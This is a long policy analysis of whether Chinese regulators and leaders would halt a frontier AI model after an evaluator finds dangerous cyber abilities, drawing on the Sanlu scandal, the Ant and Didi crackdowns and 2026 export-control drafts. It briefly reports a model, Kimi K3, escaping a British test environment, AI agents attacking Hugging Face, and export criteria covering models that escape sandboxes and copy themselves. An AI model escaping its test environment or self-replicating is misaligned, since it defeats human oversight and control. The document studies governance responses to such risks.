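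The Ministry of Commerce might offer a convenient way to act on a test result. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on the weights of very large or highly ranked models, with advance registration required immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that outside evaluations would help decide which models rank among the world's top ten. A ministry spokesperson cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure. However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft also promises automatic licenses for some open-source exports. The developer could therefore argue that its release should go ahead.

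If the CAC wanted a political decision, it would take the case to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Because Zhuang runs both the CAC and the commission's office, he could probably send the warning up quickly or block it. His staff would have to shorten a technical report for leaders with little time. "Four of ten attempts in a simulated network" could become "the model can attack critical infrastructure", which would exaggerate the result, or "the model has some security problems", which would hide its importance.

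Among the top leaders, Cai Qi could present the finding as a threat to national security. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and innovation and could point out the economic downside of acting on it. The developer might also have its own access to the leadership. Singer and colleagues note that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after R1's release. A founder with such access could tell the leaders that the problem was under control before the CAC's account reached them.

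Xi could order any kind of halt, whatever the ordinary rules allowed. In this example, holding back the weights would be the easiest compromise. It would satisfy the officials who feared attacks, preserve the model for the state, and hurt the developer less than abandoning a finished product. Before ordering the developer to stop training, leaders would have to believe that the model was dangerous even in the developer's hands, which a test of its hacking skills would not show.

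### The Sanlu milk scandal

In 2008, officials held back a warning about Sanlu, a dairy company whose infant formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical that causes kidney stones. Sanlu had nearly 10,000 workers and was one of the largest employers in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province. Some of its products were exempt from government inspection because they had passed three checks in a row.

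The dates up to September 8 come from South China Morning Post's *Food safety standards improved after crisis tarnished nations image*.

- **December 2007:** Sanlu received its first complaint about kidney problems.
- **May 2008:** Its managers held their first meeting on the issue.
- **August 2:** Sanlu told the city government, by its own account, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened.
- **September 8:** The city told the provincial government, according to the province.
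- **September 11:** The Health Ministry announced the contamination, and Sanlu recalled its products.
- **September 16:** The national quality regulator announced that 22 dairy companies were involved.

By September 21, 52,857 babies had received medical treatment and four had died, according to Economic Observer's *Timeline For China's Tainted Milk Scandal* (2008). The eventual estimate was about 300,000 sick babies and six deaths.

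The longest delay was inside the company, which took about eight months from the first complaint to report to the city. The city then held the information for five weeks. Peter Cheung, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, told the Taipei Times (2008) that local officials protect large employers because they bring jobs, tax revenue and career advancement. In the AI example, the developer and MIIT would have similar reasons to wait.

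Journalists could do little to get around the officials. CPJ's *Tainted formula story crawls out of China* reports that propaganda instructions put all food safety stories off limits before the Olympics. A Health Ministry official denied that the government had covered up the problem to protect the Games. Censorship could also block an AI warning, since the CAC both regulates AI and polices online content.

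The news reached Beijing partly from abroad. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company, owned 43 percent of Sanlu, and the New Zealand government contacted the Chinese authorities in September. The lawyer Marler reports in a blog post, *Sanlu Fonterra Melamine Baby Formula Disaster*, that Beijing denied knowing before September, while a Fonterra spokesman said the company believed Beijing had known in August. If Fonterra was right, the failure was partly due to unwillingness to act, and a faster report to the central government would not have been enough.

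One weakness of the comparison is that Sanlu's problem got stuck between a city and a province, while CAICT reports directly to a central ministry. Local protection would matter more if provincial officials received the first warning about a developer such as DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are still judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, and that local governments are seeking shares in start-ups.

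Melamine in baby formula was plainly harmful, doctors could see its victims, and no part of the government had a use for contaminated milk. An unreleased model with hacking skills has no victims, and its abilities might be valuable to the state. Officials could therefore find it easier to ignore a warning about the model, and harder to agree on what the warning meant.

Finally, the punishments in 2008 may have changed how officials behave. At least seven lost their posts, including the head of the national quality regulator. Officials who remember this have a reason to report a danger in writing and let someone more senior take responsibility, but also a reason not to commission a test whose result they might have to explain.

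### The CAC's direct line to the top

An alarming finding might well travel much faster than the Sanlu warning did in 2008, before the CAC existed. Asia Society expects AI threat assessments from the CAC and related security channels to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi sits above the cyberspace system. He is connected to both the cyberspace and national security commissions, so a warning about hacking would concern him in both roles.

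The leadership is also more receptive to warnings about AI than it was a few years ago. Xi has spoken publicly about AI safety, the state security minister has written about cyber-capable American models, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed what AI agents could do outside a test. An official presenting CAICT's report would therefore not first have to explain why a language model could threaten a power grid.

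This argument is convincing for a warning that the CAC has already accepted. It is weaker for one that starts at CAICT, because Asia Society's prediction is about assessments that come through the CAC and the security agencies. No public case shows a finding about a Chinese model's dangerous abilities taking that route.

A result could also reach the CAC informally, without going through MIIT. A CAICT representative is vice-chair of TC260's working group on AI safety and could tell CAC officials privately, but this would depend on someone being willing to act without the ministry's knowledge. It would be more reliable for the CAC to commission the test itself. CAICT would then have to report the result to the CAC. MIIT could still argue against a halt, but it would find it much harder to keep the warning from the CAC.

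## Safety policy and technological self-reliance

If a warning reached the top leaders, they would have to weigh it against their goals for the AI industry. Since 2025 they have asked developers to build systems that people can always control, and also to catch up with American rivals without depending on American technology. These aims are compatible in speeches, but they would conflict over an order to stop training a leading model, because the delay would help American competitors. By late November 2026, Beijing had announced more safety rules and proposed controls on what leaves the country, but there was no public sign that it had stopped a favored developer from training a model.

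### What leaders have said about safety

In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials, held a study session on AI. Xi warned there of "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to a mid-2025 paper by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The session evidently also covered chips. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, called it "bad news for Nvidia", the American company whose chips most developers prefer for training.

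Xi went further on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, ends by saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* called these his clearest remarks yet on AI safety.

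In the English text, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while in the Chinese text it gives development and security equal weight, which is the older and more cautious formula. Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He was addressing all countries and named no Chinese agency, test or threshold, so an official could quote the speech to support either stopping a dangerous model or letting its developer fix it.

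The NDRC's announcement of November 3, 2026 was more practical. The planned rules for a model's entire life cycle would also cover data and computing power, so they could eventually bring training under state supervision. But Báo Mới also reports that the NDRC would periodically review the rules, change any that no longer suited conditions, and keep encouraging open AI development until 2030 under the current five-year plan.

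Three weeks later, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced at a press conference on AI standards that China had led work on 78 international standards and had drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI with several other countries. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) lists deepfakes and model "poisoning", the corruption of a model through its data, as examples of these risks. Such standards help China shape what other countries adopt but put little pressure on a developer at home.

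Beijing has been much less receptive to slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American laboratories to pace the development of the most advanced models. The state newspaper China Daily called this a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A newspaper's answer to an American executive is poor evidence of what leaders would do about a specific dangerous model. Still, asking them to halt a training run would be close to asking for what Amodei proposed.

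### What leaders ask of the industry

China's leaders want companies and public bodies to use AI widely, and promote this through AI Plus, a campaign to bring AI into factories, services and infrastructure. The Carnegie paper describes the campaign as a rallying cry that signals the leadership's ambitions without assigning duties to ministries. Local officials then compete to show results. Liaoning province, for example, set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article in the party-run Global Times, reports that by August 2026 more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers used AI and generative AI had over 600 million users.

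They also want Chinese models to spread abroad, and open weights have made this possible. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year and that developers had built more than 200,000 models on Qwen. Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In a commentary published with the Sinica Podcast, Schaefer called the popularity of these models a once-in-a-generation chance to get other countries using Chinese technology.

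Open weights also help with the shortage of chips. A developer with few advanced chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers. An order that stopped releases would therefore take away a partial remedy for American export controls and a source of influence abroad.

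The third demand is self-reliance, above all in chips. Global Times praised the industry for having "blazed a new path through independent innovation and self-reliance" after foreign restrictions. A minister could cite this demand to argue against a halt, saying that China must not lose a leading developer, or for one, saying that the country's factories and power grid should not depend on a model nobody can control.

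### How far DeepSeek and Alibaba are favored

DeepSeek clearly counts as a favored developer. Its founder met with Xi and Li Qiang, and state-owned enterprises and local governments hurried to adopt its models. Doctors used them to help plan treatment, and officials used them in searches for missing people. This adoption is better evidence of official enthusiasm than of income for DeepSeek, because the Carnegie paper gives no contract values and anyone can download the weights for free.

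Officials have also guarded DeepSeek. Authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. These measures protect DeepSeek from foreign rivals, but they also give officials a say in whom it meets and where its staff travel. The reports contain no evidence that officials used this access to ask about dangerous test results.

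The evidence for Alibaba is less direct. The Carnegie paper cites a February 2025 New York Times report on Xi's embrace of business leaders, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, whose companies had been prominent targets of the crackdown a few years earlier. The Ministry of Commerce later consulted Alibaba about protecting advanced models. Alibaba contributes to self-reliance in more ways than DeepSeek. It designs AI chips, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company is targeting 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032.

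Official praise often goes to the industry as a group. The Global Times article described Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model, as one member of a "China team". If leaders mainly care about the industry as a whole, they could stop one model developer and expect others to fill the gap. Replacing Alibaba would be harder because other companies depend on its cloud, and its chips could one day replace foreign ones.

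### The Carnegie account of confidence and control

The Carnegie paper attributes changes in Chinese AI policy to how technologically strong leaders think the country is. When they think China is weak, they use technology to drive growth and regulate companies lightly. When they think it is strong, they tighten political control. The economy matters too, because strict regulation costs it more when growth is slow.

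| Period | Confidence and the economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China is catching up, and growth is around 6.5 percent | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Many in the party think China has largely caught up, and growth reaches 8.4 percent in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies and CAC rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT shows that China is behind, and growth falls to 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI and a larger role for the NDRC |
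| From early 2025 | DeepSeek restores confidence, but the economy stays weak | Labeling rules and closer oversight of DeepSeek |

The generative AI rules of 2023 best illustrate the theory. In April the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee that their training data and all model output were true and accurate. Scholars held meetings and proposed softer wording, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The July version, which was final, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Zhang Linghan titled her analysis of the final version "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

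The later filing numbers are also consistent with this. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. By then the CAC had a standard for judging them and was more confident that developers could control what their models wrote about politics.

A theory with two causes and four periods is easy to fit to the past. The first period is also a problem for it, because growth was healthy but regulation was light. A good economy was evidently not enough to bring controls, and the level of confidence in the technology explains that period better. Rules also take time to write, and the deepfake regulation took effect in January 2023, after ChatGPT had shaken the confidence behind it.

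The theory implies that leaders would be most willing to halt a developer when Chinese AI was doing well and least willing when it was falling behind. This is worrying because a developer that is falling behind may also be the most tempted to skip safety tests.

### The American restrictions of November 2026

Events in late 2026 cast some doubt on the theory. On November 19, an American rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers outside the United States. Chinese developers had been able to train on Nvidia hardware without importing it by renting such chips. Providers now need a license for any arrangement that exceeds the computing power of roughly 750 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Those that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

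American companies had meanwhile become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

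The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes the effects:

- Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of the defenses against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into 2027.
- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models. It expected a gap of a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad, because China did not have enough spare capacity to replace it.
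- Kimi K4, Moonshot's next flagship, might therefore not appear until the middle of 2027.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to as much as nine months, up from three to six. It cited an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65. The firm had recently changed its method, which may explain part of the difference.

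Under the Carnegie theory, a setback like this should have made Beijing more lenient. Officials kept announcing safety rules, but this is weak evidence against the theory because of the timing. The NDRC spoke 16 days before the American rule took effect. Only the press conference on standards came afterward, and it dealt largely with rules for other countries. The NDRC had also promised companies transition periods and room for mistakes, the kind of help the theory predicts when leaders worry about growth.

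The theory is about what leaders believe. Managers at Moonshot could know in November that their next model would be late, while officials in Beijing were still thinking of Kimi K3's success in July. A fairer test would come in 2027. If the delays became public and the NDRC then postponed or softened its standards, the theory would look much stronger.

The events of 2026 also suggest that the theory overlooks how dangerous the models themselves appear. Within a few months, officials had seen AI agents attack Hugging Face and had seen Kimi K3 escape a British test environment. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. Even leaders who felt less sure of China's position in AI could want stricter safety rules because the risks had become easier to see. This would explain the autumn's announcements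 at least as well as confidence does.

### When self-reliance slows a champion

Beijing has shown that it will accept slower progress at its leading developers for the sake of independence. Schaefer wrote in July 2026 that Beijing was taking a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips, which Chinese developers want more of. Contributors to Lawfare, an American journal on law and security, reported that practically every AI researcher they met in China said their company lacked computing power. American controls cause most of the shortage, but Chinese officials make it worse when they discourage companies from buying the Nvidia chips they can still get.

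DeepSeek has reportedly had trouble training models on Huawei's chips. The Carnegie paper instead says that R2, the planned successor to R1, might be late because DeepSeek could not get enough high-end chips. Both explanations could be true, since a company that could train easily on Huawei's chips would need foreign ones less.

Training is harder to move to new chips than inference, the running of a finished model. Huawei's Ascend 950PR supports inference for DeepSeek's V4, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026), and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have placed bulk orders for Ascend chips. DeepSeek has also been moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent. Graylin and colleagues count the engineering time that laboratories spend adapting models to domestic chips among the burdens of scarcity.

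The hardware gap remains large. Based on figures from Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do roughly 17 to 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, depending on the measure, and has twice the memory. Huawei can partly compensate by connecting many more chips, but this takes more electricity and factory capacity.

These policies are evidence that leaders do not always give favored developers whatever would help them most, but they are weaker evidence that leaders would accept a safety halt. Leaders accept slower AI development now to build a domestic chip industry that foreign governments cannot cut off. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain from the policy and can lobby for it. Stopping a dangerous model would prevent harm that might never have occurred, and no large Chinese industry would profit from the halt except the developer's competitors.

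### The draft export controls

The October 2026 draft from the commerce and science ministries would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Companies could not export technologies listed as prohibited and would need a license to export those listed as restricted.

A frontier model would need a license if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety. In October 2026 ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. DeepSeek's and Z.AI's models were below both thresholds, although their next ones could well pass the parameter threshold.

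The list of prohibited exports is more relevant to a bad test result. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, writes that it includes AI with high success rates at producing and running malicious code, evading cyber defenses, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI all test for some of these abilities or plan to. If the draft became law, a result above the limit would have a legal consequence that no grade in TC260's Framework has.

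That consequence would be an export ban. A developer could keep training the model and offer it to customers in China, subject to the usual filing. An export ban makes some sense for cyberattacks, because keeping the model in China limits who can misuse it, but little sense for loss of control, because a model that escapes sandboxes and copies itself is also dangerous inside China.

The ministries behind the draft were probably protecting valuable technology as well as preventing harm. A ministry spokesperson said that the controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times. But The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the list also includes chip designs and software for combining different makers' chips, which carry no misuse risk. The same package covers solar technology. Ranking in a global top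 ten is also a sign of commercial value more than of danger. Safety concerns alone might not have led to the same list.

Most of the proposal was still a draft in November, but the duty to register exports in advance was already in force. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. Officials could therefore get advance notice of some releases, which they previously had little legal power to demand.

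The headline of Concordia AI's newsletter analysis called the draft "not the end of open weight". Several facts support this reading. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, and open-source exports would qualify for automatic licenses. A few weeks after the draft, the NDRC promised continued support for open AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the world's highest-ranked open-weight model in late November. The ministries also could have chosen stricter controls. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in the summer went as far as barring public release.

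Officials could later make the automatic license harder to get, however. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was leaving the models available while making clear that it could cut them off. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* similarly expects that officials might introduce different rules for different levels of risk. If the draft took effect, it would give the state a much clearer legal basis for halting a release of weights abroad than the laws on public services do.

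The draft could also backfire in the short term. ChinaTalk warns that exempting models that are already public gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules are final. Developers who rush would have less time for safety tests.

### Restrained releases in 2026

Several leading developers held something back in the second half of 2026. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson linked these decisions to the government's signals about AI risk, but did not report that any agency had ordered a company to act. The companies may have been anticipating such an order, or they may have had business reasons of their own.

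Alibaba's decision is the easiest to explain commercially. On November 16, a month after the draft, it released Qwen4-Max without its weights and promised smaller models soon. Alibaba had long kept its largest models closed, with one exception, so this was a return to its usual practice, even though the timing made it look like a response to the draft. Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces the practice back to 2024 and identifies Qwen3.8, whose weights came out in August 2026, as the first open model in the Max class.

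Alibaba also earns money when customers pay to use a model through its cloud. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), written in April, six months before the draft, connects Alibaba's closed models to a goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. The draft may have strengthened Alibaba's preference for keeping the weights private, since releasing Qwen4-Max openly could have required a license. Alibaba also added stronger security measures to the model, and concern about misuse may have played some part. But it would probably have had good reason to keep the weights private even if no official had mentioned export controls.

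Anticipation better explains why Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, Tencent in Hy4 and Moonshot in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under the draft, a model that was too good at such attacks could not leave China at all, so companies that wanted foreign users had a strong reason to stay below the limit. Neither company had to give up much revenue, because few legitimate customers need a model that attacks networks.

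The draft was probably not the only reason. Concordia AI's newsletter reported Moonshot's cyber restrictions on October 29, only 13 days after the draft appeared. Removing a skill by changing the training data would normally take longer, so Moonshot may have started earlier, perhaps after Kimi K3's escape in the British test. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. He may simply have believed that the model needed limits.

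These changes reduce the danger but do not remove it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thought that leaving attack material out of training balanced cost and effect well, but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

In August, before the draft, Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. It had taken part in the Ministry of Commerce's talks that summer, so it knew that officials were considering limits on releases. It could use the delay to show that a developer can manage the risk itself, by reviewing the model's security and warning organizations about weaknesses in their systems. The delay also had little downside for Z.AI and drew attention to how capable the model was. Z.AI then published the weights, which is probably the outcome it wanted from the start.

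All four companies acted while they still had a choice, and none is known to have stopped training a model. Officials may prefer voluntary restraint because it spares the state from judging a technical dispute or taking the blame for a mistaken order. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. Judging by Beijing's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects it would then shut off access before sharing what had happened.

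## Cases in which the state stopped leading technology companies

The state imposed restrictions on Ant Group and Didi, whereas the developers that held back models in 2026 chose what to restrict and for how long. In November 2020 the authorities stopped Ant's share listing, the largest ever planned, two days before trading was due to begin. Eight months later the CAC barred Didi from signing up new users, two days after the company's listing. In both cases officials objected to the company's conduct well before they published any violations. The AI cases of 2026 concern content, labels, companion chatbots and a foreign purchase, and none is known to have begun with an evaluator finding a dangerous capability.

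### Ant's share listing

Ant, the payments and lending company linked to Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise $34.4 billion, China Daily reported, about $5 billion more than the record set by the oil company Saudi Aramco. In October Jack Ma, who co-founded both Ant and Alibaba, had attacked China's financial regulators and banks in a speech in Shanghai.

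On November 2 the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the Shanghai listing the next day, and Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) mentions the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology, and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing". It does not accuse Ant of any violation. In a later notice about refunds, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) described the suspension as a decision by Ant and its underwriters.

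The decision probably came from much higher up. Anonymous Chinese officials told the Wall Street Journal that Xi had personally ordered regulators to investigate Ant and stop the offering after Ma's speech, according to a Reuters summary in Malay Mail (2020). Neither Ant nor the government had confirmed the report when Reuters covered it.

Officials also had reasons for the suspension that were unrelated to Ma's behavior. IFR, a financial news service, attributed it to new rules on online lending, and Fortune (2020) reported that Ant would face the same limits on capital and leverage as banks. A large lender with too little capital can endanger the financial system. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, The Wall Street Journal later reported that investigators had found, weeks before the planned listing, that Ant's filing obscured who owned parts of the company. The hidden owners included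 well-connected business figures. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* also mentions Boyu Capital, an investor whose role was already known and where a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin was a partner.

So officials may have had findings against Ant before Ma spoke. But the listing stayed on schedule until they summoned him, which suggests that his speech, or Xi's reaction to it, at least determined when they intervened.

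Ant is still the best precedent for a halt based on risk. Regulators stopped the company because they feared a danger to the whole financial system, and they did so before any new shareholder was harmed. They could act this early partly because the four agencies that summoned Ma both understood lending and had power over it. No group of agencies is known to have both the expertise and the power to do the same for frontier models.

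Ant's regulatory overhaul ended on July 7, 2023, when the authorities fined it 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million). Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023) reports that Ant had broken laws on corporate governance and consumer protection. Ant also had to close Xianghubao, a crowdfunded medical aid service, and compensate the users. The authorities listed the violations two years and eight months after the suspension. The securities regulator said that platform companies had corrected most of their outstanding problems and that it was moving to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). By then the wider crackdown had wiped out billions in market value (Chen and Liu, *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, 2023).

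### The antitrust case against Alibaba

On December 24, 2020, seven weeks after Ant's suspension, the State Administration for Market Regulation raided Alibaba. On April 10, 2021, the agency fined the company 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China. It based the penalty on evidence it had collected from Alibaba and competing platforms, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021).

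Starting in 2015, Alibaba made merchants choose between selling on its platform and selling on a rival's, a practice known as "choose one from two", according to the legal website China Justice Observer (2021). The company had to end the practice and, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2021), confirm its compliance for the next three years. It could keep selling everything it had sold before.

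Of the cases from the crackdown, the Alibaba fine comes closest to the order a safety halt would follow, an investigation and then a penalty. However, the practice Alibaba was fined for was more than five years old when the investigation began. Stanway and Murdoch (2021), in *China fines Alibaba record $2.75 billion for anti-monopoly violations*, describe years of laissez-faire antitrust enforcement before the case and intense scrutiny of Ma's companies after his speech. The violation was real, but the agency could have found it years earlier. A known fault in a company's products can apparently go unpunished until political attitudes change.

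### Didi

Officials probably saw Didi's decision to go ahead with its New York listing in June 2021 as its offense. Sources told Reuters (2022) that officials had urged the company to wait while the CAC reviewed its handling of data. So the CAC was already worried about Didi's data before it opened the formal review, but it had not finished checking whether the worry was justified.

The restrictions on Didi came before the on-site investigation. After the CAC opened its review on July 2, app stores removed 26 Didi apps, according to Pandaily's *Didi Resumes New User Registration After Lengthy Review by Chinese Authorities* (Reuters counted 25). Seven agencies sent a joint team into the company a couple of weeks later. SHINE's *Changing gears as Didi gets nod to resume new user registration* lists the agencies, which included the CAC, the police and state security ministries, the tax authority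 and the Ministry of Natural Resources. The last was probably included because it oversees mapping.

On July 21, 2022, a year after it began its review, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4 percent of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). A CAC spokesperson listed 16 violations, including collecting screenshots from passengers' photo albums, but the public notice of the penalty had little detail, as the law blog Inside Privacy (2022) noted. Some of the illegal collection went back to June 2015. The CAC opened the case against Didi based on what it had found during the review, according to China Justice Observer's *China Imposes Administrative Penalty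 against Didi for Cybersecurity* (2022).

Didi also lost market share. It had 90 percent of the ride-hailing market before the clampdown and 70 percent in the six months from March to August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). It left the New York exchange within a year of joining. The CAC let it register new users again from January 16, 2023, after a ban of a year and a half. Zhu and Yang (2023), in *China lifts 18-month ban on new Didi users as tech crackdown wanes*, treated the approval as a sign that the company's overhaul was ending.

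At Moonshot's usual pace, an 18-month ban on new releases would block about three major models. Didi could rely on its many existing customers and still had 70 percent of its market near the end of its ban. An AI developer whose rivals release a better model every few months would probably lose its customers sooner.

### Whether a finding or a judgment came first

Officials decided that Didi had defied them and might be a danger, and they restricted it before sending in experts. The sequence is less clear for Ant because the lending rules and the reported investigation of its owners came before the suspension, but Xi's reported order best explains why the exchange acted when it did. Alibaba was investigated before it was penalized, but officials had probably decided to act against it before the investigation began.

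The findings were not necessarily pretexts. Didi held the travel records of a large part of China's urban population, and a government could reasonably want to check them before foreign investors and regulators took an interest. Investigators in any country also usually publish violations late in the process, and officials may have had good evidence that they did not disclose.

In these cases, though, technical staff mostly supplied evidence to leaders who were already concerned. This matters for an evaluator such as CAICT because supplying such evidence, though useful, is very different from raising an alarm that nobody has asked for. Beijing would probably act within days against a developer that published a model's weights after officials had told it to wait. Such a developer would resemble Didi far more closely than one that quietly got a bad test result.

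### The rules on human-like AI services

The AI cases of 2026 were much milder. On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. The rules took effect on July 15. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares them with the draft from December 2025 and finds that the agencies had narrowed or clarified several provisions, generally in ways that made compliance easier:

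- The draft covered all human-like AI. The final rules cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and they exempt tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants.
- The draft required a person to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking about suicide. Under the final text the company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
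- The agencies renamed the chapter on "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation" and added childcare to the uses they encourage.

Under the tightened rules for children, companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14.

The agencies dropped the duty to have a person take over, even though it was meant for people at risk of suicide. It would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, and the newsletter had predicted that requirements of this kind would not survive. The ban on virtual partners for minors, which the agencies kept, also costs companies money, but few of them would want to argue against it in public. A rule requiring developers to delay their most capable models would be closer to the takeover duty, and they would have months to lobby against it.

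ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed their personalized agents, which were AI characters, on July 15. Some users complained about losing a long-term companion. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment" and gave users until October 15 to export their conversations before it deleted them. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, told Ma and Zhang that the two companies probably wanted to reduce their legal risk and spend less on a product with little commercial future.

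Liu is probably right about both motives. Two rivals are unlikely to have chosen the same day by chance, and it was the day the rules took effect. But the rules still allowed companion services for adults if a company checked users' ages, limited addictive use and reviewed the content. ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have decided that meeting these conditions was not worth the effort. ByteDance had launched a paid version of Doubao with agent features only weeks before, so it was hardly giving up on agents.

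A company's statement that it acted for its own reasons is weak evidence, since the Shanghai exchange ordered a suspension itself but attributed it to Ant and its underwriters. Still, no report mentions a private order to Doubao or Qwen. The closures removed a feature and left the underlying models unchanged. They show that a rule can make leading developers withdraw a service before any regulator acts against them, at least when the service earns little.

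### The 2026 enforcement campaign

The CAC's enforcement campaign affected far more products, though most were not leading ones. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the agency announced the four-month campaign on April 30. In the first phase, inspectors looked for models without the required filing, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content.

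By July 6 the authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Global Times (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report uses a broader verb, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"), so some products may have received a lesser penalty. The authorities also deleted more than 6 million pieces of content and took action against 26,000 accounts.

On June 26, Shanghai's internet office announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents from platforms in the city. If the national figure includes these, nearly all the products it counts were agents on Shanghai platforms, some of them set up for sports gambling. Removing thousands of small agents does little harm to the industry and requires no judgment about what a frontier model can do.

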